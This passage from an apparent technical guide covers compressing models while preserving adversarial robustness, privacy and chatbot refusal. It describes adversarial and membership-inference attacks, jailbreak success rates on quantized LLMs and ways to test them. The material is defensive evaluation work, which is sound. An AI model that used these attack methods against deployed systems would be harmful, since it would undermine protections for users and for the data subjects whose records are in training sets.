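Fu and colleagues compared sequential and joint versions on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100. For the sequential version, they trained the model with DP-SGD and then quantized it with ordinary post-training methods. For the joint version, they started from the private model and continued training it with DP-SGD and quantization-aware training together, using HAWQ, which gives more bits to sensitive layers. At 4 bits and $\epsilon = 5$, a gradient-based attack was 49.98% and 50.08% accurate on two sequential versions and 50.00% accurate on the joint one. The same attack was 87.7% accurate on the full-precision model without a defence.

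All three results are equivalent to guessing, so they don't favour either order. Any advantage of joint training would have to be higher accuracy at the same privacy budget. Differential privacy lowered accuracy more than the other defences in the study, but the comparison used training accuracy and different quantization methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the order. The joint version also uses private data in two stages, and Fu and colleagues don't explain how the stages share the budget. If each stage used the full $\epsilon = 5$, the total under basic composition would be 10, while the sequential version would stay at 5.

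Fu and colleagues recommend dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, as the best compromise between privacy and accuracy. With 15% dropout, attack accuracy on the 4-bit models was between 50% and 53%. But they tested defences against two attacks and reported only average accuracy. One of those attacks found almost nobody at the 1% limit, even on an undefended model. Dropout may still leave a few unusual records exposed, and it provides no bound on how well a better attack could do.

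Other joint methods include a measure of leakage in the compression objective. *Safety and Performance, Why Not Both?* (2024) argues for optimising both goals because a compressed model can inherit what the original memorised, and Aubinais and colleagues suggest training quantized models to increase their indicator $r$ along with task performance. Such methods might reduce leakage in models for which DP-SGD would reduce accuracy too much. However, if they compute the leakage term from private records after differentially private training, they use the data again and need additional privacy budget, whereas plain rounding would have kept the original guarantee without any.

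## Choosing among compressed models when objectives conflict

A developer who tries several compression methods, sparsities or bit widths usually finds that no candidate is best on size, accuracy and every protection. The developer can easily discard dominated candidates, those for which another candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Choosing among the rest, the Pareto front, requires deciding how much each objective matters.

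### A choice between two pruned networks

The benchmark by Piras and colleagues includes three strong versions of ResNet18 with 90% of the weights removed:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 83.38% | 45.40% |
| FlyingBird | 80.69% | 46.49% |
| PwoA | 83.29% | 45.35% |

HARP dominates PwoA, but its leads in clean and robust accuracy are only 0.09 and 0.05 points. HARP and FlyingBird are both on the Pareto front because HARP's clean accuracy is 2.69 points higher, while FlyingBird's robust accuracy is 1.09 points higher.

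A weighted sum combines clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ into one score, $(1-w)\,C + w\,R$, where $w$ is the weight on robustness. FlyingBird scores higher when $1.09\,w > 2.69\,(1-w)$, which means $w > 2.69/3.78$, or about 0.71.

If attackers perturb a share $w$ of the images that the classifier sees, this sum is its expected accuracy. FlyingBird is the better choice only if more than 71% of the images are adversarial, which few products would face. But errors on adversarial images may do more harm than ordinary errors. If 5% of the images are adversarial, FlyingBird becomes the better choice once an error on one of them is about 47 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

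A developer who can't estimate such ratios can set hard limits on all objectives but one and optimise the remaining one. Requiring at least 82% clean accuracy rules out FlyingBird, and HARP then has the highest robust accuracy. Requiring at least 46% robust accuracy leaves only FlyingBird. No candidate meets both limits, so a developer who needs both has to find another candidate or relax a limit. Hard limits can also reject a model over a tiny difference, as a minimum of 45.5% robust accuracy would reject HARP for falling short by ten of the 10,000 test images.

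Comparing networks at different sparsities also helps. HARP's version with 95% of the weights removed matches the clean accuracy of its 90% version, reaches 45.69% robust accuracy and has half as many weights, so it dominates the 90% version. FlyingBird's 90% version is preferable to this smaller network only if $w$ exceeds 0.77.

### Candidates that no weighted sum selects

A weighted sum can miss a candidate on the front whatever the weights. The benchmark contains such a case in VGG16 at 95% sparsity, where three methods are undominated:

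| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 80.26% | 41.21% |
| HYDRA | 76.58% | 42.61% |
| FlyingBird | 75.22% | 44.47% |

HYDRA beats HARP only if $w$ is above 0.72 and beats FlyingBird only if $w$ is below 0.42. No weight satisfies both conditions, so HYDRA never ranks first. On a plot of the two accuracies, HYDRA lies about one point of robust accuracy below the straight line from HARP to FlyingBird. A weighted sum can select only candidates on the outer edge of the plot, so it can't select those that lie where the front is non-convex, meaning that it bends inwards.

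HYDRA may still be the right choice if the product needs at least 76% clean accuracy. FlyingBird falls below that limit, and HYDRA has the highest robust accuracy of the methods that meet it. Applying hard limits can therefore identify candidates that a weighted sum can't.

This also matters for joint optimisation, because the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}$ is a weighted sum. Trying many values of $\lambda$ can leave a gap in the middle of the front, even if training finds the best network for each value.

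### Searching for new candidates

Gradient methods can look for a direction that improves all objectives at once. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_2$ that of the adversarial loss. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm finds the shortest weighted average of the two,

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \big\| \alpha\, g_1 + (1-\alpha)\, g_2 \big\|_2^2,$$

and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose $g_1 = (4, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their plain average is $(1.5, 1)$, and a small step against it lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss. The shortest average is $(0, 1)$, with $\alpha = 0.2$, and a small step against that lowers both losses equally.

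When the shortest average is zero, no direction improves both losses, so the algorithm stops. Each run produces one network, and the developer has little control over where it lies on the front. The method also needs gradients, which discrete choices such as bit width don't have.

Evolutionary search needs only a score for each objective, so it can handle those choices. NSGA-II, one of the most widely used algorithms, treats a candidate as a list of settings, such as a sparsity, a bit width and a value of $\lambda$. It works as follows:

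1. Create a population of, for example, 50 random candidates and measure every objective for each one.
2. Choose parents by repeatedly taking the better of two random candidates. Combine the settings of pairs of parents and change a few at random, until there are 50 children.
3. Measure the children and pool them with the existing population.
4. Sort the pool into fronts. The first contains every undominated candidate. Set those aside, and the undominated candidates among the rest form the second front, and so on.
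5. Fill the next population with whole fronts, best first. If the last front doesn't fit, keep the candidates with the fewest close neighbours.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of generations.

Piras and colleagues tested ten pruning methods on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity. Applying step 4 to these methods puts HARP and FlyingBird in the first front, PwoA alone in the second, and RADMM, the ADMM-based method of Ye and colleagues, alone in the third. A population limited to three would contain HARP, FlyingBird and PwoA.

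For step 5, NSGA-II calculates a crowding distance for each candidate $i$ in the front:

$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{f_j(i^+) - f_j(i^-)}{f_j^{\max} - f_j^{\min}}$$

Here $i^+$ and $i^-$ are the neighbours on either side when the front is sorted by objective $j$. Candidates at the ends get an infinite distance, so the search keeps the extremes and spreads the others out. NSGA-II can also handle hard limits by ranking any candidate that meets them above any candidate that doesn't.

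Sorting into fronts becomes less informative as the number of objectives grows. If 50 candidates have independent random scores, on average about 4.5 are undominated with two objectives and about 19 with four. Many-objective algorithms, which are designed for more than three objectives, therefore rely more on other rules to choose within a front.

### Searches that include a protection

Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, used such an algorithm to distil two language models for code, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, from 499 MB to about 3 MB. The two tasks were detecting duplicated code and detecting security vulnerabilities. The method, MORPH, searches over student settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, with four objectives: accuracy, size, arithmetic per prediction, and robustness to renaming.

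To measure robustness, Panichella had ChatGPT-3.5 rename functions and their parameters with synonyms, which doesn't change what the code does. A prediction flip occurs when the student's answer changes anyway. An earlier distillation method, AVATAR, had raised CodeBERT's flips on duplicate detection from 32 to 172 in 4,000 tests.

MORPH reduced flips by an average of 47% compared with AVATAR, and arithmetic by 25%, at about the same size. Accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on duplicate detection and hardly changed on vulnerability detection. However, MORPH also trains its students on renamed code, which AVATAR doesn't do. An ablation shows how much that contributed to the median number of flips:

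| Task and original model | AVATAR | MORPH without renamed training code | Full MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, CodeBERT | 129.5 | 46 | 34.5 |
| Duplicates, GraphCodeBERT | 123 | 60.5 | 53 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 444 | 405 | 326 |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 423 | 385 | 284 |

Without the renamed training code, about 70% of the reduction on vulnerability detection disappeared. A sequential method could also train on this code, so AVATAR trained on it would have been a fairer baseline. On duplicate detection, nearly 90% of the reduction remained without the renamed code, but CodeBERT's student had only 87.13% accuracy, compared with 96.43% for full MORPH.

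Flips are also a weaker test than an attack, because each piece of code has only one renamed version and an attacker could try many. A classifier that always gives the same answer never flips and can be tiny, so it may stay on the front despite being useless, unless the developer sets a minimum accuracy. Panichella instead chose the final student closest to 3 MB from each front. Allowing 6 MB reduced CodeBERT's flips on duplicate detection from 34.5 to 20, fewer than the original model's 32. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on energy-aware distillation, still describes MORPH as the state of the art.

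Privacy can also be an objective. *Optimizing Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency in Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) covers federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send model updates to a server. The method minimises privacy leakage, loss of model performance and training cost, using a version of NSGA-II that penalises candidates for exceeding limits on leakage or cost. The attacker is a server that tries to reconstruct data from the updates, not someone who has the finished model file. A low leakage score also doesn't provide a guarantee as differential privacy does, because the score depends on how the developer measures leakage.

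Yue, Lin and colleagues (2020, *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search*) used multiple-gradient descent to design an adversarially robust network instead of compressing an existing one. Their search balances accuracy, robustness and model size when choosing the architecture, while ordinary training sets the weights. They report robust networks with comparable accuracy on clean images.

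NSGA-II optimizes only the objectives it is given, so using it doesn't by itself make a compression method preserve a model's protections. *A Structure-Agnostic Multi-Objective Evolutionary Weight-Sharing Compression Framework for Deep Neural Networks* (Khosrowshahli, Rahnamayan and Ombuki-Berman, 2026) uses it to trade accuracy against compression ratio alone. The method compressed a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by a factor of 20.8 with at most a 1% drop in accuracy. The resulting Pareto front doesn't show robustness, which can fall long before clean accuracy does. Robust accuracy would be straightforward to add as a third objective, because the search needs only measured scores. Evolutionary search can also generate adversarial examples for distillation, but it then chooses between perturbed inputs, not between compressed models.

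### Composite scores

Some developers may prefer a single number for ranking models. Huang and colleagues propose one in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, the Secure Operational Efficiency Score. It combines accuracy on MMLU, the share of harmful prompts refused, a privacy score, energy per token, memory and latency. The paper describes scaling all six measures to between 0 and 1, but the published scores match a formula with raw units:

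$$\text{score} \approx 1000 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} \times \text{refusal} \times \text{privacy}}{\text{joules} \times \text{gigabytes} \times \text{milliseconds}}$$

Multiplication does penalise a weak protection more than averaging does. A model with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 has a higher average than one with 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70, but a lower product. Huang and colleagues say that a model therefore can't make up for a severe weakness in security. Their own results contradict this:

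| Build | Harmful prompts refused | Memory | Latency per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, 4-bit | 3 of 10 | 2.11 GB | 47.0 ms | 0.47 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, full precision | 9 of 10 | 6.35 GB | 57.0 ms | 0.37 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, 4-bit | 10 of 10 | 2.00 GB | 84.6 ms | 0.62 |

Phi fulfilled or failed to clearly refuse seven of the ten prompts, yet it outscored the full-precision Granite, mostly because it needed a third of the memory. Latency affects the score even more than memory does, because Huang and colleagues estimated energy as 50 watts multiplied by latency. Latency therefore counts twice, and halving it quadruples the score. If Phi's latency fell from 47 to 41 milliseconds, Phi would also outscore the 4-bit Granite, which refused every prompt.

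Huang and colleagues calculated the privacy score by comparing the model's loss on unusual strings placed in its prompt with its loss on random strings. This may show how well the model uses its prompt, but it doesn't show whether a person's record was in the training data.

One selection procedure first removes models that exceed memory and latency limits, then picks the remaining model with the highest composite score. Adding minimums for refusal and privacy to the first step would prevent it from choosing a small, fast model that fails either one. The composite score could then help choose among the models that pass.

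### Noisy measurements and the cost of search

Huang and colleagues' results also show how unstable such a score can be. They list the same 4-bit Llama file twice, once under full precision and once under 4-bit quantization, with identical accuracy and memory. Its latency was 61.3 milliseconds in one test and 70.1 in the other, which largely explains why it scored 0.98 in the first and 0.73 in the second. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.82, so which model ranks higher depends on which Llama test is used.

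Measurement errors can similarly change a Pareto front. HARP dominates PwoA on ResNet18 by nine clean images and five attacked ones, so another training run could easily put PwoA on the front. FlyingBird's lead in robust accuracy is larger, but the weight at which it wins is sensitive to error. If its true lead were half a point larger or smaller, the threshold would move from 0.71 to 0.63 or 0.82.

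Noise also makes the best candidates look better than they are, because a search tends to keep those with lucky measurements. A robust accuracy of 45% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If 50 equally robust candidates had independent errors, the highest measured value would be about 1.1 points too high on average, which is as large as FlyingBird's lead over HARP. A developer should therefore keep candidates that are only narrowly dominated, then retest the finalists on new images, ideally with several training runs of each.

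An evolutionary search is slow if every candidate has to be trained. Panichella's search evaluated 50 candidates in each of 100 generations. At about nine minutes of training per student, those 5,000 evaluations would have taken 750 hours. MORPH avoids training every candidate by training a sample of students and fitting surrogate models that predict accuracy and flips from a student's settings. The search then takes 3.5 seconds, excluding the time to train the sample. Training 100 students, for example, would take 15 hours. The search may also favour settings for which the surrogates predict better results than training would produce, so the developer has to train and test the chosen student.

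Searching for adversarially robust models takes even more computation, since each candidate may need adversarial training. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (2022) describes an earlier search by the same researchers that was slow because it had to train every architecture. It also describes LEMONADE, a method that saves time by evaluating model size, which is quick to calculate, more often than accuracy. A developer could similarly discard every candidate that exceeds the memory limit before training any of them.

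With private training, searching among candidate models also uses up the privacy budget. If a developer trains 50 candidates on the same private records and wants a total $\epsilon$ of 2, basic composition allows each candidate an $\epsilon$ of only 0.04. Choosing the settings on public data first avoids most of this privacy loss.

Compressing only the best full-size model takes less computation than compressing several, but it can discard the model that would have performed best after compression. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) tested six models that divide images into labelled regions. After structured pruning removed half of the best full-size model, its accuracy was 61.22%. Another model, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50, had 70.97% accuracy after pruning, the best of the pruned candidates, and shrank from 106.71 to 30.30 MB. The ranking changed again when the researchers measured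 latency and other behaviour on real devices. They recommend starting with several strong models and ranking them again after compression and after deployment.

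## Testing the compressed model before release

Before testing, the developer should record which build is being tested. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the record needs to include the bit width, checkpoint, quantization method, group size, calibration data, unquantized layers, engine version and hardware. The developer should test the exact file to be released in the software that will run it, using the app's prompt template, sampling settings and cache precision, then run the original model on the same inputs for comparison.

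### Running the file on the device

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one image classifier on several processors, at full precision and in 8-bit form. At full precision, every pair of processors tested gave the same answers on all 1,000 images. The 8-bit file gave identical answers only on two processors that used the same integer routines. Between processors with different routines, 35 to 42 answers differed, although overall accuracy held steady because the changes cancelled out. Shin had only one unit of each device.

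The failure was much more serious on a Qualcomm chip for phones and cars, which did not use the scales stored in the file. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the model compiled and ran without an error message. The 8-bit model ran 1.8 times as fast as the full-precision one on a Raspberry Pi 5, but 1.65 times slower on an Arm core that lacked the right instruction.

Converting a model file to another format creates a new build, so the developer has to repeat the tests after each conversion. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, exported a single 8-bit model to three formats for Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, and the outputs diverged across most combinations. A quick first check from *Intelligence per Iteration* (2026) compares accuracy on the device with the full-precision model's accuracy on the same inputs. It classes a build as correct if it keeps at least 95% of that accuracy,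 broken if it keeps less than half, and degraded in between. This check would catch the Qualcomm failure, but a build can pass and still have lost much of its robustness or refusal.

### Attacking a classifier hard enough

An attack can fail on an input even though a different perturbation of that input would fool the model, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two reasons why even PGD can miss such perturbations. Its step size is fixed, and its usual loss can stop providing a direction. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class, the gradient of that loss is

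$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a two-class model gives scores of 5 and 0. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%, which leaves a gradient large enough for PGD to follow. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it lowers the wrong class's probability to about $e^{-500}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then zero as well, so PGD fails even though the model is no harder to fool.

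Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid such failures. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all scores are multiplied by the same factor. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers. For all but two, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 points. They still describe AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack.

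Research on pruning was slow to adopt AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues count nine of 26 methods whose papers used it (their table lists ten), though only a few of the methods are older than the attack. Where published PGD results could be compared with their AutoAttack retest, the published figures were 1.7 to 6.37 percentage points higher. The largest gap was for TwinRep on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, where the published figure was 49.30% and the retest gave 42.93%. The change of attack may not explain the whole gap, because they also retrained the networks with the original code, and some sparsities differed.

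Huang and colleagues warn that the flat slope of the rounding function in a quantized classifier can defeat a simple gradient attack without making the model any safer, a problem known as gradient masking. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found signs of masking when activations were quantized, but no apparent robustness when only the weights were. Testers can expose masking by comparing a direct attack, prepared on the model itself, with one transferred from a different network. The direct attack should do more damage, so a result where it does less suggests that the gradients are misleading. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports such a result for a 2-bit network, which was more accurate under the direct attack than under the transferred one.

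A developer can avoid much of this problem by computing adversarial images on a floating-point reconstruction of the model, as an attacker would, and then running those images through the compressed model on the phone. The developer can also test the compressed model with Square Attack and with adversarial images computed on the full-precision original.

### Robustness at several perturbation sizes

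*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) defines a robustness curve as robust accuracy plotted against perturbation size. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool model A on five images are 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10, in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the model was already wrong. For model B they are 0, 0, 9, 11 and 12. At 2/255, A is right on 80% of the images and B on 60%. At 8/255, A is right on 20% and B on 60%. Which model is more robust depends on the perturbation size, which is also why the ranking of HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA changed with the size of the attack.

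*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends these curves because choosing a single perturbation size, or a particular way to measure size, can bias a comparison. AutoAttack needs a separate run for each point on the curve, while a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation on each image, gives the whole curve in one run. Piras and colleagues first tuned such an attack on 2,048 images for each model, because a badly tuned one would raise the entire curve. For the example image filter, a developer could draw the curve with a minimum-norm attack and then run AutoAttack at the specified 4/255.

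### The paired test for refusal

For a chat model, the original and the compressed copy should answer the same prompts, because some prompts are much easier to refuse than others. Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts gave these results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| | 4-bit copy fulfilled it | 4-bit copy did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original fulfilled it | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

The original fulfilled 180 prompts and the copy 139, a drop of 41/400, or 10.3 points. McNemar's test uses only the 67 prompts on which the two models differed. If quantization had no overall effect, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 is

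$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{13} \binom{67}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{67} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the shift. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 if two separate groups of 400 prompts had given the same rates.

Kaya also tested 8-bit copies as a null comparison, in which little should change. Their predictions on ordinary text were almost identical to the originals'. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the judge's label still changed between original and copy on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. But the overall rates moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, with confidence intervals that included zero. Many replies were so close to the boundary between refusing and complying that a tiny change could tip them either way.

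Even a harmless change to a model can make it fulfill some prompts that the original refused, so a list of such prompts is not evidence of damage. The developer needs to know whether they outnumber the prompts that the original fulfilled and the copy refused. An 8-bit copy is an imperfect baseline for harmless change, because compression could have caused a real shift in its refusals too.

### Margins and numbers of prompts

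To show that two models behave alike, the developer chooses a margin in advance and checks that the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely inside it. The lack of a significant difference isn't enough, because a test with ten prompts would hardly ever find one, even if the models differed. Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction. With a forced opening, the automatic judge's labels gave the 4-bit Llama an interval of −3.0 to +3.0 points, which is inside the margin. The smaller set of human labels gave −9.1 to +10.7, which extends beyond it on both sides, although both estimates of the shift were close to zero.

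Such margins are rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none that stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also compared 1,707 pairs of results from public evaluations. The overall scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

The number of prompts needed depends on $d$, the share of prompts whose label changes. To detect a shift of $\delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly

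$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

In Kaya's jailbreak test, labels changed on about 17% of prompts. At that rate, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 530 prompts, and a test with 400 would miss such a shift about a third of the time. If labels change on only 8% of prompts, about 250 are enough.

The example specification, which allows the copy's attack success rate to be at most 2 points above the original's, is harder to meet. Only an increase matters, so the developer can use a one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64. Even if compression has no effect, the developer needs about 2,600 prompts at $d = 0.17$ to have an 80% chance of showing that the copy meets the specification. Showing equivalence in both directions takes more prompts. Singh's sample-size formula for equivalence uses 0.84, which gives only about a 60% chance of success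 when the true difference is zero. The correct value for an 80% chance is 1.28.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows that a small margin can be hard to meet. On 542 programming tasks with a 3-point margin, the Q4_K_M build of a 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, but the Q4_K_M builds of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly failed after correction for multiple tests.

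### Checking the judge

Thousands of replies are too many to label by hand, so developers use a language model as a judge. Kaya's judge agreed with human labels on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies from the three models. Raw agreement can mislead when most replies are harmless, because a judge that always answered "harmless" would also score well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

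Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the model with 90% agreement, chance would give about 79%, so kappa was only 0.52. Two of the three models fell below Kaya's preset threshold of 0.60. The judge classed 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. One person produced all the human labels, so they aren't a perfect standard either.

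Small judge models can completely miss compliance with jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), every ordinary judge with 7 to 9 billion parameters under-reported compliance, with rates as low as 0.0% on a set of replies where larger judges and people found substantial compliance. These judges still passed checks of overall agreement because most of the replies were refusals. Counting how often a judge uses each label takes little effort and would reveal one that never reports compliance.

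Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting violent content than unsafe financial advice. A developer should therefore hand-label some replies in each category. Kaya's procedure makes good use of limited time by covering every pair of replies that the judge labelled differently, plus a random sample of the rest.

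The harmless requests should include both plain ones and ones that look suspicious. Kaya used 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, and 210 harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Quantization hardly changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the first set, but lowered it from 21.0% to 12.4% on the second. All three uncompressed models refused between 17% and 26% of the XSTest prompts, so they would fail the example specification's 3% limit if it used this test.

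### A screen based on refusal wording

A cheaper screen could show which builds need the full tests. Kadadekar proposes one in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, the Refusal Template Stability Index, which measures how much the wording of refusals has changed. It uses four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. The index is

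$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the change in feature $i$ from the original, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk.

The index flagged all ten dangerous builds (the nine described earlier and one borderline case) and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. But Kadadekar fitted the index's weights to these same 45 builds. Refitting the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, although the features and cutoff still came from the full set.

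A simple rule does almost as well on these data. Testing every AWQ and GPTQ build, and every GGUF build below 4 bits, would also catch all ten and leave 22 builds untested. That rule also benefits from hindsight, and it would miss the one Q4_K_M build that Kadadekar rejected after the full tests. The index also needs the model's replies to harmful prompts, which a developer could have judged directly.

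### Scoring privacy attacks

As in the privacy tests described earlier, a developer should count the training-set members that an attack identifies at a low false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends a rate of 0.1% or less and uses two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy can mislead. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but only the first seriously compromises anyone's privacy.

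False positives matter as well, because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might check. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training data. An attack that finds half of the members but wrongly flags 10% of non-members produces 500 correct matches and 9,900 false ones. An attack that finds 5% of members but wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members produces 50 correct matches and 99 false ones, so the people it flags are far more likely to be members.

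A simple attack based on the model's loss was 60% accurate on Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier but identified no training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It was good only at recognising non-members. Measuring such low rates takes many records, since 0.1% of 1,000 non-members is one record.

Weak attacks make a model look safer than it is in privacy tests too. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang and colleagues tested 2-bit models on Tiny ImageNet with two versions of LiRA. The version that needs less compute, whose shadow models never include the record being tested, found almost no members at the 0.1% false-positive limit. The full version found 9.8% to 13.1% of them. For language models, *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that good estimates at low false-positive rates often require training too many models to be practical. A low score from a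 low-compute attack on a chat model is therefore weak evidence of privacy, and the developer has to rely more on what went into the training data or on differential privacy.

### A fair test of joint and sequential methods

The same tests can compare ways of producing a compressed model. For a fair comparison, the final models should take up the same space on the device, counting quantization scales, adapters and any weights kept at higher precision. If speed matters, they should also meet the same latency limit.

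The joint method and the sequential pipeline should start from the same original model and receive the same total training compute. If the joint method uses 20 GPU hours searching under the defence loss, the sequential pipeline should get 20 more GPU hours of retraining with the defence. Both also need the same data, including adversarial examples, safety prompts and calibration text. The comparison of MORPH with AVATAR broke this rule.

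Each method should get the same number of trial settings, chosen on data separate from the final test. The sequential pipeline should also use a good simple pruning rule, such as LAMP. Piras and colleagues found that papers proposing complicated pruning criteria rarely compared them with simple ones.

The final attack should be equally strong against both models, so it must be adapted to each one. It should also differ from the attack in the joint method's training loss, because that method has an advantage on the objective it was trained on. The refusal test should use harmful prompts that neither method has seen. The privacy test should use the same strong membership attack at the same false-positive rate for both models, or the same total $\epsilon$ if both methods use differential privacy.

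One run of each method is not enough to show which is better. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ using identical calibration text for both, then repeated the comparison with five random draws of that text. In five of eight combinations of model and test, changing the draw reversed which method performed better. A joint method should therefore outperform the alternatives across several training seeds and calibration samples before a developer adopts the more complicated procedure.
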